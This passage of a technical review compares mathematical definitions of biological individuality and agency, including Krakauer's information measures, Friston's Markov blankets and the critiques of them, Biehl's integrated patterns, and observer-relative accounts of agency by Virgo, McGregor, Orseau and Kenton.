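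They also ran the measures on a slightly richer, probabilistic model in which S and E each take one of two values. Three parameters set how strongly S′ depends on S, on E, and on the combination of the two. A strong dependence on E appeared as environmental determination when the environment was random, but as organismal individuality when the environment had memory, because the system's state then carried information about a slowly changing environment. Strengthening the combined term made the model resemble XOR. Organismal individuality then remained only where S′ also depended strongly on S, and colonial individuality was clearest where S′ depended only weakly on S and E separately.

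### Where the system stops

In 2014, Krakauer and colleagues planned to find an individual's boundary by starting with a few variables, adding others one at a time, and keeping each one that improved the scores. But adding a variable to the system can never lower A* or A.

If two cells each copy their own value forever and never influence each other, one cell alone has A* = 1 and the pair has A* = 2. Colonial individuality is also 1 for the single cell and 2 for the pair, and environmental determination is 0 for both. The measures therefore have no penalty for treating two unrelated cells as one individual. The whole world always scores at least as well as any part of it, and its environmental determination is 0 because nothing is outside it.

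By 2020, Krakauer and colleagues conceded that A* and A can't fix a precise boundary, and they suggested penalizing the system for its size. A fixed penalty per variable would not separate the two cells. At any penalty below 1 bit, the pair still scores higher than the single cell, and at any penalty above 1 bit, both scores are negative. Krakauer and colleagues left the question of how best to divide a system to future work and presented the measures as capturing different aspects of individuality.

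The number of candidates is also a problem. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables allow 2<sup>n</sup> − 2 divisions into system and environment, or 65,534 for 16 variables. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to a model ecosystem, where the variables are the populations of different species. A group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and adding any other species would make the prediction worse. This criterion sets a boundary, but unlike A*, the measure it uses must be able to fall as the system grows.

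### Why an average fixes one division for every history

A search that uses mutual information can choose a different set of variables at each time step, but it cannot make the choice depend on what happened in a particular history, because mutual information is an average over all histories.

Suppose a world has two patches of grid, and a coin toss decides which one contains a still block. Each patch's state, "block" or "empty", predicts its next state perfectly, so each patch has A* = 1. The two patches also get the same score on every other measure, which gives an algorithm no basis for including one and leaving out the other, even though only one of them contains a block in any given history.

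One remedy is to replace the average with a value for a single history. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) develops a related notion for cellular automata from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. But two exact copies of an object have the same content, so no property of that content can tell them apart. The paper therefore measures separation by the information that objects share under interventions, which are deliberate changes to part of the world.

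### How to compute a Markov blanket

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. If a cell's membrane is a Markov blanket, someone who knew the membrane's full state would learn nothing more about the cell's interior by examining the surrounding water.

*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) uses Markov blankets to find organism-like structures in a simulation. It divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences directly, and active states, which it does not. Internal states influence the outside only through active states, and the outside influences internal states only through sensory states. This loop resembles the perception-action loop, but here the interactions determine which variables are internal and which are external.

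The computation starts from a matrix W that records which subsystems influence which. A blanket around a chosen set consists of everything the set influences (its children), everything that influences the set (its parents), and everything else that influences its children. The matrix

B = W + W<sup>T</sup> + W<sup>T</sup>W

encodes all three, where W<sup>T</sup> is W with the direction of every influence reversed. Friston picks the internal subsystems first. The principal eigenvector of B gives each subsystem a value that reflects how far it belongs to the most interconnected cluster, and he takes the eight subsystems with the largest values. Applying B to these eight yields their blanket.

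A row of seven subsystems, each of which influences its immediate neighbours, shows the result on a small scale. Let only the fourth be internal:

```
   1         2         3         4         5         6         7
external  sensory   active   internal   active   sensory   external
```

Subsystems 3 and 5 are in the blanket because each influences 4 and is influenced by it. Subsystems 2 and 6 are in it because, like 4, they influence 3 and 5. Subsystems 2 and 6 are sensory because the outside acts on them directly, and 3 and 5 are active.

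### What the simulated soup showed

Friston's "primordial soup" contains 128 subsystems that move about and have internal variables, which he compares to chemical concentrations. Subsystems within one unit of each other affect each other's chemistry. They repel each other strongly at close range, but those in similar chemical states also attract each other, and a weak force draws everything towards the centre. He prevents a randomly chosen third from affecting the chemistry of others.

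After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston computed the blanket from all the interactions of the last 256 seconds. The eight internal subsystems lay close together, with the blanket around them, and the active subsystems lay beneath the sensory ones. He compares this arrangement to the protein skeleton that supports a cell's membrane. The comparison deserves some caution, because the row of seven has the same layers, which follow there from the definitions and the short range of the influences. Friston also chose the number of internal subsystems himself.

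He then tested whether the inside carries information about the outside. He summarised the chemistry of the internal subsystems over 512 seconds and used it to predict the movements of each of 82 external ones. He repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real connection. Five external subsystems scored higher than the best score in the reversed data, which he calculates would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. The best-predicted subsystem was the one farthest from the internal cluster. Because the summary included internal states from before each movement and up to 16 seconds after it, the test shows a statistical connection but not a forecast. Friston notes that influence runs both ways between inside and outside, which leaves open whether the inside registers outside events or helps to cause them.

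In a last experiment, Friston stopped the active, sensory or internal subsystems from chemically influencing their neighbours. The undamaged cluster kept its shape for another 512 seconds, but it broke up in all three damaged cases, most severely when the internal subsystems lost their influence. Friston calls this evidence of a simple autopoiesis, and it does show that the cluster depends on interactions among its parts. But subsystems without chemical influence had also drifted to the edge of the soup in the undamaged run, so some of the breakup may reflect a general tendency of such subsystems in this simulation. Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis also requires a system to produce its own components, and the cluster produces none.

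Friston says that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because gas leaves its surface so fast that no pattern of interactions lasts. This clearly excludes the flame, which the closure of constraints left uncertain, but the same reason could also exclude some organisms. A blanket requires interactions that change slowly compared with the states themselves, so a cell qualifies only if its surface changes slowly enough.

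Markov blankets are also plentiful, since an animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of their cells. Friston conjectures that living things have blankets with unusually low entropy, but he notes that a petrified stone has low entropy too. He suggests that organisms differ from the stone because they move among their possible states while returning to a limited number of them.

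### From a blanket to beliefs

Friston's larger claim is the free energy principle, which says that anything with a Markov blanket will appear to infer what is happening outside it and to act so as to preserve itself. The argument applies to ergodic systems, in which the share of time spent in each state settles down to a fixed probability p* over a long enough period. (A bacterium that dies and never returns is not ergodic over its whole history, but Friston has processes of seconds to hours in mind.)

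Write ψ for the external states, s for the sensory, a for the active and λ for the internal. Let q(ψ|λ) be a probability distribution over external states that depends on the internal state. One can read q as the system's belief about the outside. The free energy is

F(s, a, λ) = −ln p*(s, a, λ) + D[q(ψ|λ) ‖ p*(ψ|s, a, λ)].

The first term is large when the system is in a state it rarely visits. The second, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the belief is from the true probabilities of the external states. It is zero only if the two are the same. The argument then runs as follows:

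1. On average, an ergodic system moves towards its more probable states, though by a winding route.
2. The motion of the internal and active states does not depend directly on the external states, so one can describe it using p*(s, a, λ) alone.
3. There is a belief q for which the same motion also descends the free energy F.
4. Both descriptions can be right only if D contributes nothing to the motion, so its slope must be zero.
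5. The belief therefore equals the true probabilities, and the internal states appear to have worked out what is outside.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, dispute most of these steps. They show that the simplified equations behind step 2 do not hold for all systems with a blanket. They also prove by counterexample that step 3 is wrong if taken literally, because a belief that depends only on λ can't always match probabilities that also depend on s and a. If q may also depend on s and a, step 3 becomes true but trivial, since one can then define q to be the true probabilities. Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because a slope of zero means only that small changes in the internal and active states leave the divergence unchanged, and the divergence can still be large.

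Biehl, Pollock and Kanai object that researchers have used "Markov blanket" for two different conditions, and they prove that neither implies the other. This is their most important objection for finding individuals. In 2013, the condition concerned which states directly influence which. In later work, such as *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, the condition is that internal and external states are statistically independent once the blanket's state is known.

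Even when the inside and outside of a system influence each other only through a blanket, they may not be independent given the blanket's present state. Suppose a noisy sensor measures the outdoor temperature, which changes slowly, and a memory inside the device averages the sensor's readings. The sensor is the blanket, since the outdoors influences the memory only through it. But because the average smooths out the noise, someone who knows the sensor's present reading can still learn more about the outdoor temperature from the memory. Many systems that remember their past input will have the same problem.

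One of the later formulations also removes some of the influences between kinds of state. Combined with the 2013 condition, this leaves a chain in which external states interact with sensory ones, sensory with active, and active with internal. Sensory states then don't directly influence internal states, and active states don't directly influence external ones, so the names "sensory" and "active" may no longer fit, according to the critique. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* includes a diagram of a bacillus with this structure, in which the cell's surface represents the sensory states and the filaments beneath it represent the active ones.

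Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined when linear systems with random noise and weakly coupled parts meet the requirements of the free energy principle. They argued that the principle, as usually written, reveals little about the behavior of many physical systems. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, replied that the derivations he discussed were largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He accepted that the usual version is unsuitable for certain simple systems, and conjectured that a version about paths through time, instead of momentary states, would restore the principle's explanatory power. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, added that the critics misinterpreted the relation between free energy and the improbability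 of a state.

The 2013 version of the claim that having a Markov blanket implies having beliefs remains unproven, because a conjecture can't replace the flawed proof. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai leave open whether the proof can be fixed, and they exempt from their criticism models that simply assume an agent that minimises free energy. Blankets can be computed whether or not the claim is true, because one can divide a soup into inside, blanket and outside without attributing beliefs to anything. The conflict between the two definitions of a blanket is a bigger problem for using blankets to pick out individuals, since the same soup may have different boundaries under each.

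### Blankets that move

Markov blankets avoid Krakauer's difficulty with histories because one can compute W separately for each run. They can also track an individual whose particles change, if one recomputes W over time. Friston did not test this much in his soup, since he pooled the interactions from 256 seconds into one matrix and then followed the same subsystems.

Movement is harder to handle when the variables are places rather than particles. In a cellular automaton, every cell always influences the same neighbours, so W is the same whether a glider is passing or the grid is empty. Biehl and colleagues noted in 2016 that it was unclear how to apply the method to such a world. Biehl adds in his thesis that a method that finds structures separately at each time step must still match them up between steps. When two similar structures collide and one emerges, the method does not determine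 which of the two it is, if either.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents an algorithm for detecting Markov blankets that move. It gives each element of a system a label (internal, blanket or external) that can change over time. An internal element must become part of the blanket before it can become external, and the chance of a change depends only on the state of the blanket. One example is a travelling wave, which passes through a medium whose elements stay in place, so describing it by location requires a moving blanket. The algorithm fits the labels on the assumption that the large-scale behaviour has blanket structure. A successful fit is therefore better evidence of where an individual is, if the data contain one, than of whether they contain one.

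### Patterns whose parts make one another likely

The 2016 paper by Biehl and colleagues scores spatiotemporal patterns instead of sets of variables. Cut a pattern x into parts x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>k</sub>. The evidence that the parts belong together is the same log ratio as for the two hand-laid coins:

log₂ [ p(x) / ( p(x<sub>1</sub>) × p(x<sub>2</sub>) × … × p(x<sub>k</sub>) ) ].

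A pattern is integrated if this figure is positive for every way of cutting it into two or more parts. In his thesis, Biehl calls the lowest of these figures the pattern's complete local integration.

The requirement about every cut is what excludes accidental combinations. Take the two cells that each copy themselves, follow them for two time steps, and let each start as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose both start as 0:

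| Pattern | Cut | Probability of the pattern | Product for the parts | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell: 0, then 0 | between the time steps | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Both cells: 0, then 0 | into four single values | 1/4 | 1/16 | 2 |
| Both cells: 0, then 0 | between the time steps | 1/4 | 1/16 | 2 |
| Both cells: 0, then 0 | between the cells | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

One cell's history is integrated, with a score of 1 bit. The pair's history scores higher when divided into single values, but zero when divided between the two cells, so it is not integrated. Krakauer's organismal individuality is also higher for the pair, at 2 compared with 1 for one cell, but it does not show that the pair is two separate things.

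Biehl also proves that if a way of cutting an entire history into parts scores lower than every finer cut, each of those parts is an integrated pattern. In the two-cell world, cutting between the cells scores 0 and every finer cut scores at least 1, so the two single-cell histories are integrated patterns.

Biehl and colleagues expect organisms to be more strongly integrated than rocks. One half of a bacterium makes the other half much more probable, because half a bacterium very rarely occurs alone. This is less true of a rock, because half a rock is still a rock and small rocks are common. Biehl notes that soap bubbles are integrated too, so integration does not distinguish living things from everything else.

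### The three measures and the three challenges

Biehl and colleagues compared the methods by asking whether each could represent metabolism, motility and counterfactual variation (agents in different places, or none at all, in different histories). The table follows their assessment, apart from the later algorithm for moving blankets:

| Measure | Metabolism | Motility | Counterfactual variation |
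|---|---|---|---|
| Organismal and colonial individuality | yes, with a new set of variables at each step | yes, in the same way | no, the sets are the same in every history |
| Markov blanket computed from interactions | yes, if the variables describe particles | yes for particles, doubtful for places with fixed interactions | yes, if the variables describe particles |
| Integrated pattern | yes, in principle | yes, in principle | yes, in principle |

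Any spatiotemporal pattern, integrated or not, would get the same three answers as the last row, so the table does not show that highly integrated patterns are the ones a biologist would call individuals.

### Tests on a four-by-four grid

To find out, Biehl and colleagues ran the Game of Life on a grid of 4 × 4 cells whose opposite edges join, with all 65,536 starting states equally likely. They looked only at steps 8, 9 and 10, by which time many short-lived patterns have disappeared. They calculated the score only for the finest cut, because a pattern of 42 cell values has roughly 10<sup>37</sup> possible cuts, too many to check one by one. A positive score on the finest cut is necessary for integration but not sufficient, as the two copying cells show.

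The team first scored the whole grid in different histories. An empty grid scored 4.9, and the two best histories (ignoring symmetrical versions) scored 81.9 and 85.4. Histories in which something happens thus score higher, though the team admits that they would also score higher on a count of live cells.

Next they took one history with a moving pattern and searched all patterns that include exactly 14 cells at each of the three steps. The best scored 54.4 and the worst 32.5. The best pattern included different cells at different steps, which they take as a sign that the measure can deal with metabolism and motility. This is weak evidence, because the worst pattern also changed its cells from step to step, and because the grid has only 16 cells, so the search only chose which two to leave out at each step. The complete grid scored slightly higher than the best of these patterns, at 55.0.

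To test for counterfactual variation, they moved the starting state down by one cell. The cells that had made up the best pattern now scored 39.8. When they moved the pattern down as well, the score returned to 54.4. The score had to return to this value because every cell follows the same rule and all starting states are equally likely, so moving everything together can't change any probability. The test therefore only illustrates that the measure can give different answers for different histories.

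Biehl and colleagues call these results inconclusive. They had hoped to find familiar objects, such as the bar of three cells that flips back and forth, but on such a small grid every cell is close to every other and almost everything depends on everything else. Larger grids quickly become impractical because the number of possible states rises from 65,536 on a 4 × 4 grid to about 34 million on a 5 × 5 grid and 69 billion on a 6 × 6 grid.

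### Actions and perceptions of a pattern

Suppose that some criterion, integration or another, has supplied a set of patterns that count as individuals. A pattern's values are already fixed from beginning to end, so it is hard to see how it could do anything. Biehl and Polani, in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, answer this by comparing it with other individuals that could have existed in its place. An individual x acts at time t if another possible history contains an individual y such that:

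1. x and y occupy the same variables at time t;
2. the rest of the world is the same at time t in both histories;
3. x and y differ at the next step.

It is then impossible to tell from the environment at time t which of the two futures will follow. The difference at the next step may be in value or in extent.

The definition is very permissive. In the world of two copying cells, the history "0, then 0" of one cell counts as an action because "1, then 1" could have occurred beside the same neighbour, yet a cell that keeps its value forever hardly does anything in the ordinary sense. If the environment always held a copy of the cell's value, the cell would no longer act, even though its own rule was unchanged. A Parkinsonian tremor would also count as an action if it could not be predicted from the surroundings. Biehl and Polani accept that random events can qualify, and expect the criterion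 for individuals or a later requirement about goals to exclude them.

Their definition of perception starts with all the individuals that share a given past, and all the environments in which at least one of them could exist at time t. Two environments count as the same perception if they give the same probabilities for what the individual will be like next. If a bacterium would continue in the same way whether there was sugar to its left or nowhere, the two situations would be one perception for it. The copying cell has only one perception, because nothing outside it affects its next step. When the individuals are the possible histories of the agent variable in a perception-action loop, this definition gives exactly the usual sensor values.

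The definition of perception gives a unique answer only if two individuals with the same past never occur together in one history. Cell division can break this condition. If each daughter cell counts as a continuation of the mother, two individuals with the same past exist after the division. Biehl and Polani can still define perceptions for a selection of such individuals, but the selection is arbitrary. With a reward for survival, the modeller had to decide what happens to a cell when it divides. Here, the same question becomes a condition on which patterns may count as individuals.

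Biehl and Polani don't require an action to have a purpose, and leave defining goals to future work. They also relate their definition to what observers know. People rarely call a sunrise an action, because they understand it well enough to predict it, whereas the mechanisms that move an animal are hidden or poorly understood. An event that meets their definition of an action is unpredictable to every observer in its environment. Other events may look like actions to one observer but mechanical to another who knows more.

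## Mathematical accounts of agency as an observer's description

On an as-if account, a system is an agent in so far as someone can consistently describe it as one. The idea comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. An observer who takes the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to the thing and expects it to act sensibly in the light of them. (Dennett's third option, the design stance, relies on what a thing's makers built it to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time.)

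Predicting a chess computer's next move from the currents in its circuits would be hopeless in practice, but a good player can often guess the move by asking what would help the computer win. As Biehl and Virgo summarise Dennett's view in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), an observer should interpret a system as an agent if the intentional stance gives better predictions than the physical stance. The computer can therefore count as an agent without making its own parts or having anything at stake in the game.

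Simon McGregor turned this into a mathematical programme. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, he objected in 2016 that the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues describe how agents appear, and that they are hard to formalise. His alternative compares what a system does with what a theory of rationality would recommend. In his 2017 version, a system is an as-if agent relative to a theory and a set of parameters, such as particular beliefs and preferences, if its effects on its environment roughly match the decisions the theory prescribes for those parameters. A thermostat can meet this definition. McGregor and his co-authors think it is worth explaining in what sense it does, even if thermostats turn out to lack something that true agents have.

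### Beliefs in a counter

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when an observer can read a system's internal states as beliefs. They start from a machine, which is a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule for the next state. An interpretation adds a model of a hidden variable and of how that variable produces the inputs. It also adds an interpretation map, which assigns to each state of the machine a probability distribution over the hidden variable.

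The interpretation is consistent if the assigned probabilities change as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, says they should. In the simplest case the hidden variable h never changes. Let ψ(h|y) be the probability that the map assigns to h when the machine is in state y, and let φ(s|h) be the model's probability of input s given h. Whenever s takes the machine from y to y′, consistency requires

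ψ(h|y′) = ψ(h|y) φ(s|h) / Σ<sub>k</sub> ψ(k|y) φ(s|k),

where the sum runs over all possible values k of the hidden variable.

Consider a counter that adds 1 for each 1 it receives and subtracts 1 for each 0. An observer supposes that the inputs are tosses of a coin that lands on 1 either two thirds or one third of the time. A 1 is twice as likely from the first coin as from the second, so it doubles the odds in favour of the first. A 0 halves them. If the observer reads the state n as odds of 2<sup>n</sup>, each change in the counter is therefore an exact Bayesian update. Virgo and colleagues use biases of 3/4 and 1/4, for which odds of 3<sup>n</sup> work equally well:

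| State n | Probability of the 2/3 coin | Probability of the 3/4 coin |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Someone who examined only the counter could not tell which column gives its "real" beliefs. Any pair of biases q and 1 − q also fits, so there are infinitely many such interpretations.

Some interpretations of the counter are inconsistent, however. A 1 followed by a 0 returns the counter to its earlier state, so the two inputs must cancel out as evidence. Suppose the coin lands on 1 either 90% or 50% of the time. A 1 then multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 1.8 and a 0 multiplies them by 0.2, so together they should reduce the odds to 36% of their earlier value. But the counter is back in its earlier state, so no mapping from its states to beliefs about this coin is consistent, unless those beliefs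 assign probability 1 to one of the two possibilities from the start.

Suppose someone wires the counter to a turnstile that sends a 1 when a person enters a room and a 0 when a person leaves. The counter now shows how many people are in the room, and there is no coin. The coin interpretation is still consistent, because it depends only on how the counter responds to its inputs. Virgo and colleagues accept this because they want to allow for systems that reason correctly from a false picture of the world. (Work on the free energy principle usually derives a system's model from its actual environment, which rules out such cases.) They also leave open whether something beyond the machine's dynamics, such as its designer's intention or its evolutionary history, could single out one interpretation.

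Exact consistency is also fragile. Suppose a fault in the counter could send it from any number to any other, with some tiny probability, whatever the input. After a 1, the machine might then be in any state, so every state would have to express the belief that a 1 justifies. All states would express the same belief, leaving only trivial interpretations. Virgo and colleagues prove this for machines with discrete states. Consistency depends on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are, so a fault that happens once in a billion years has the same effect as one that happens every minute. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate inference, which most physical systems would presumably need.

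### Adding a goal

Under this interpretation, the counter has beliefs but no goals or actions. Biehl and Virgo add both using a partially observable Markov decision process. They give the machine outputs that depend on its current state. An observer can interpret the machine as solving a decision problem if its states can be consistently read as beliefs about the hidden state and its output in each state is the action that maximizes expected discounted reward given those beliefs. The machine never receives the reward, which exists only in the interpretation.

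Attributing a goal as well as beliefs need not narrow down the possible beliefs. Suppose the counter switches on a lamp whenever it stands at 2 or more, and an observer reads the lit lamp as a bet that the coin favours 1s. If the biases are 2/3 and 1/3, the odds that the coin favours 1s are 2<sup>n</sup> when the counter stands at n. If a correct bet earns 1 and a wrong one loses 3, betting is profitable on average when these odds are above 3, which holds from n = 2 onwards. If the biases are instead 3/4 and 1/4, and a wrong bet loses 5, betting is profitable when 3<sup>n</sup> is above 5, again from n = 2 onwards. The lamp is optimal on both readings, because the larger loss from a wrong bet offsets the more confident beliefs.

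Biehl and Virgo also work through a problem whose optimal solution Edward Sondik published in 1978. It has two hidden states and two actions, and the actions affect both what happens next and how informative the observations are. Their machine stores a single number between 0 and 1 and takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and the other if it isn't. The number can be consistently interpreted as the probability of the first hidden state, so their definition applies to at least one machine whose actions affect the hidden state, as well as to passive counters.

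They count the machine and the decision problem together as an agent, so one machine can be part of many agents. They don't claim that all agents are rational, or even that all agents have beliefs and goals. They assume that someone has already identified the machine. For ways to do that, they refer to work on individuals and boundaries, including Biehl's own.

### Interpreting behavior alone

A system's internal workings are often unknown, so McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, consider only its policy, which gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. They couple this policy to an imagined environment that also produces a success signal, which the system can't observe. A policy is optimal for the environment if no other policy makes at least one success more likely. The imagined environment represents the beliefs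 and desires that the observer attributes to the system.

Every policy is optimal for some such environment, if only for one in which nothing the system does affects its chances. McGregor and his co-authors also prove a stronger result. A policy is the only optimal one for some environment if and only if it is deterministic. The proof has two halves:

- For a deterministic policy, imagine an environment in which the first departure from the policy permanently ends any hope of success. No other policy does as well.
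- A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, so is each policy in it, and the random policy is not the only best one.

A chess program and a thermostat with a fixed rule thus each have a goal that completely specifies their behavior. The first half resembles the reward that someone constructs to fit whatever a system does, and it explains as little. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* concedes that it will rarely be useful to say a system acts as it does because it believes it must act in exactly that way. The framework identifies which attributions are consistent but doesn't rank them. McGregor and his co-authors call a way to do so a crucial missing component, since Dennett thought the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others.

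Limits on what a system can do can change which policy is optimal. Suppose a driver must leave a road at the second exit but can't remember whether she has already passed the first. If she always turns off, she leaves too early, and if she always drives on, she never leaves. If she drives on with probability p at each exit, she succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The only optimal policy without memory is therefore to choose at random, by tossing a fair coin at each exit. An observer who judges whether a policy is optimal has to decide which other policies to compare it with.

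The framework also produces an odd form of Bayesian updating. Suppose a hiker needs at least one distress call to get through and thinks it 90% likely that her first call did. If it did, a second call from the valley would also get through, but if it didn't, only a call from the ridge will. She should climb to the ridge, because her choice matters only if the first call failed. An observer who inferred her beliefs from the climb alone might conclude that she was sure it had failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a system's policy is the best of all possible policies, one can always attribute beliefs to it that update as if it had learned that it has not yet succeeded. They call this value-laden filtering. For such a system, one can also restore ordinary updating by redescribing the environment so that success can occur only once. But value-laden filtering can fail for a system that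 is only the best among those with some limitation, as it does for the driver without memory.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, try to measure how useful the intentional stance is. They describe a system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that maps its history to its next output. As an agent, it pursues a goal in an environment. Each kind of description assigns a probability to the observed behavior, averaged over a weighted list of possible rules or possible goals. If the observer starts by considering both kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

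P(agent | behavior) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>),

where M<sub>g</sub> and M<sub>d</sub> are the two averages.

Three of Dennett's examples motivate the comparison. A falling stone is better described by physics, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because describing it as a device ("start heating when the room is too cold") is about as simple as describing its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature"). A neural network that plays Go well is hard to describe as a device, because that takes a long list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short.

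They tested the method with a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from what is directly in front of it and its last move, which allows hundreds of trillions of rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The cost of a description is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the triangle's moves, so a lower cost is better:

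| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device (0.92) |

The agent description is more than 900 times as probable for the triangle that goes straight to a balloon. The detour also counts as an agent's behavior, because a simple reactive rule is even worse at explaining how the triangle got there.

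The method classifies the fourth path as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues included agents that occasionally switch goals. Without these, the penalty for the agent description rises to 92.1, and the method classifies the path as a device's. In another test, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the method classified it as a device. One could describe it as wanting to avoid walls, but the list contained only goals about balloons.

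Orseau and colleagues also consider all computable devices, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. One of these programs contains a planner, so any agent can also be described as a device. This description is longer by a fixed amount, which stops mattering as the behavior gets longer. They therefore suggest penalizing programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so almost everything may now look like an agent. They propose penalizing goals as well, for example by doubling the length of each goal's description. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends partly on the size of the penalty on goals.

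McGregor and his co-authors doubt that behavior can separate agents from devices at all, since every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some goal. Their theorem doesn't refute Orseau and colleagues, who ask whether goals from a given list explain the behavior better than rules from another, not just whether some goal fits. A goal tailored to each step would normally need a long description and so get little weight. But the theorem does show that the distinction between agents and devices depends on the choice of lists and weights. Orseau and colleagues largely accept this, and call the resulting probability subjective.

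### Changing what an action does

Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test in *Discovering Agents* (2022). Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A driver who is told that the car's steering has been reversed turns the wheel the other way. A stone rolling down a slope would roll the same way whatever its rolling caused. The test requires intervening on variables or on the rules that connect them, so watching the system is not enough.

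A thermostat shows why the timing of the intervention matters. If someone replaces a house's boiler with a cooling unit, the thermostat still closes its switch when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so it fails the test. If the manufacturer had known beforehand that the device would control a cooling unit, they would have reversed the switch, so the thermostat passes a test that includes the manufacturer's decisions. Biehl and Virgo identify this dependence on the design process as a difference from their own definition, which considers only the finished machine.

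Kenton and colleagues' method requires a list of variables, from which it identifies decisions and goals. A variable for "the switch" can turn out to be a decision, but the position of one molecule in the switch probably won't. The method doesn't indicate that a trillion such positions should have been combined into one variable.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues hold that each of the 2009 conditions depends on a reference frame, and they regard such choices as unavoidable. Whether a program adapts, for example, depends on how the observer describes it. Suppose a program keeps a table of what to do in each situation and revises the table every evening. It adapts if the observer describes it as a rule from situations to actions, since that rule changes daily, but not if the observer describes it as a rule from its entire history to actions, since that rule never changes.

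All the accounts in this section fix part of such a frame before they begin:

| Account | What someone must supply | What it then determines |
|---|---|---|
| Virgo and colleagues | a machine with its inputs, and a model of a hidden variable | whether the machine's states can express beliefs about the variable |
| Biehl and Virgo | a machine with inputs and outputs, and a decision problem | whether the machine also acts optimally on its beliefs |
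| McGregor and colleagues | inputs, outputs and the complete policy | for which imagined environments the policy is optimal |
| Orseau and colleagues | inputs, outputs, an environment, and weighted lists of rules and goals | how probable it is that the system is an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | variables, and the results of interventions | which variables are decisions and goals |
| Abel and colleagues | a reference frame | nothing by itself, since their claim is about every such measurement |

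Even if a measurement requires a choice, some choices can be better than others. Ice melts at the same temperature whether people state it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Defenders of closure would say that a cell's organisation makes one boundary better than the others, and Abel and colleagues would have to show that it seems better only because of the frame. The beaver's dam suggests that there is some support for Abel and colleagues' view, at least for boundaries.

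### A gap between the system and its description

In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) credit interpretation maps with clarifying how a system's dynamics relate to an observer's description. But they object that these accounts assume a system that already regulates itself successfully and don't explain how such a system comes about.

Their own account starts from a loop. A cell doesn't respond separately to every molecule. Its signalling network reduces a vast number of molecular details to a few quantities, which they call internal coarse-graining, and these quantities then limit what the molecules do, which they call downward causation. (They don't mean a new physical force, only a constraint.) An observer also reduces the details to a few quantities, but possibly to different ones. Horibe and Suzuki define two gaps:

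- **The internal gap** lies between the state that the system's own dynamics anticipate and the state that occurs. A bacterium normally swims towards sugar. If the concentration becomes harmful, its condition no longer matches what it anticipated, and it turns back.
- **The external gap** lies between the system's own dynamics and the observer's model of them.

They then apply the account to a range of systems:

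| System | Coarse-graining by the system itself? | Downward causation? | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | no | no | none |
| Neural network that compresses images | yes | no | none |
| Spinning governor that regulates a steam engine | no | yes | none |
| Large language model | yes | yes | none, because designers set its objective |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | minimal |

Humans are at the top of Horibe and Suzuki's scale. The language model and the bacterium both have the full loop, so the scale has to distinguish them by the loop's origin. For Horibe and Suzuki, a system whose objective comes from a designer is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues also consider a system's origin, but for them a designer can make a system an agent if the designer would have built it differently for a different world.

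Horibe and Suzuki say that the external gap persists in a bacterium because the bacterium can reorganise in ways that no fixed model predicts. *E. coli*, for instance, turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken this response. But the lineage changed over generations, and no single bacterium reorganised itself. A fixed model could also include the rules by which a system reorganises. Horibe and Suzuki grant that such a complete model is possible in theory, but say that the gap would still matter because it concerns how the dynamics arose, not how well anyone predicts them. In that case, an observer couldn't measure the gap by comparing a model with behaviour. They also acknowledge that their present measures are external evaluations.

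### What starts an act

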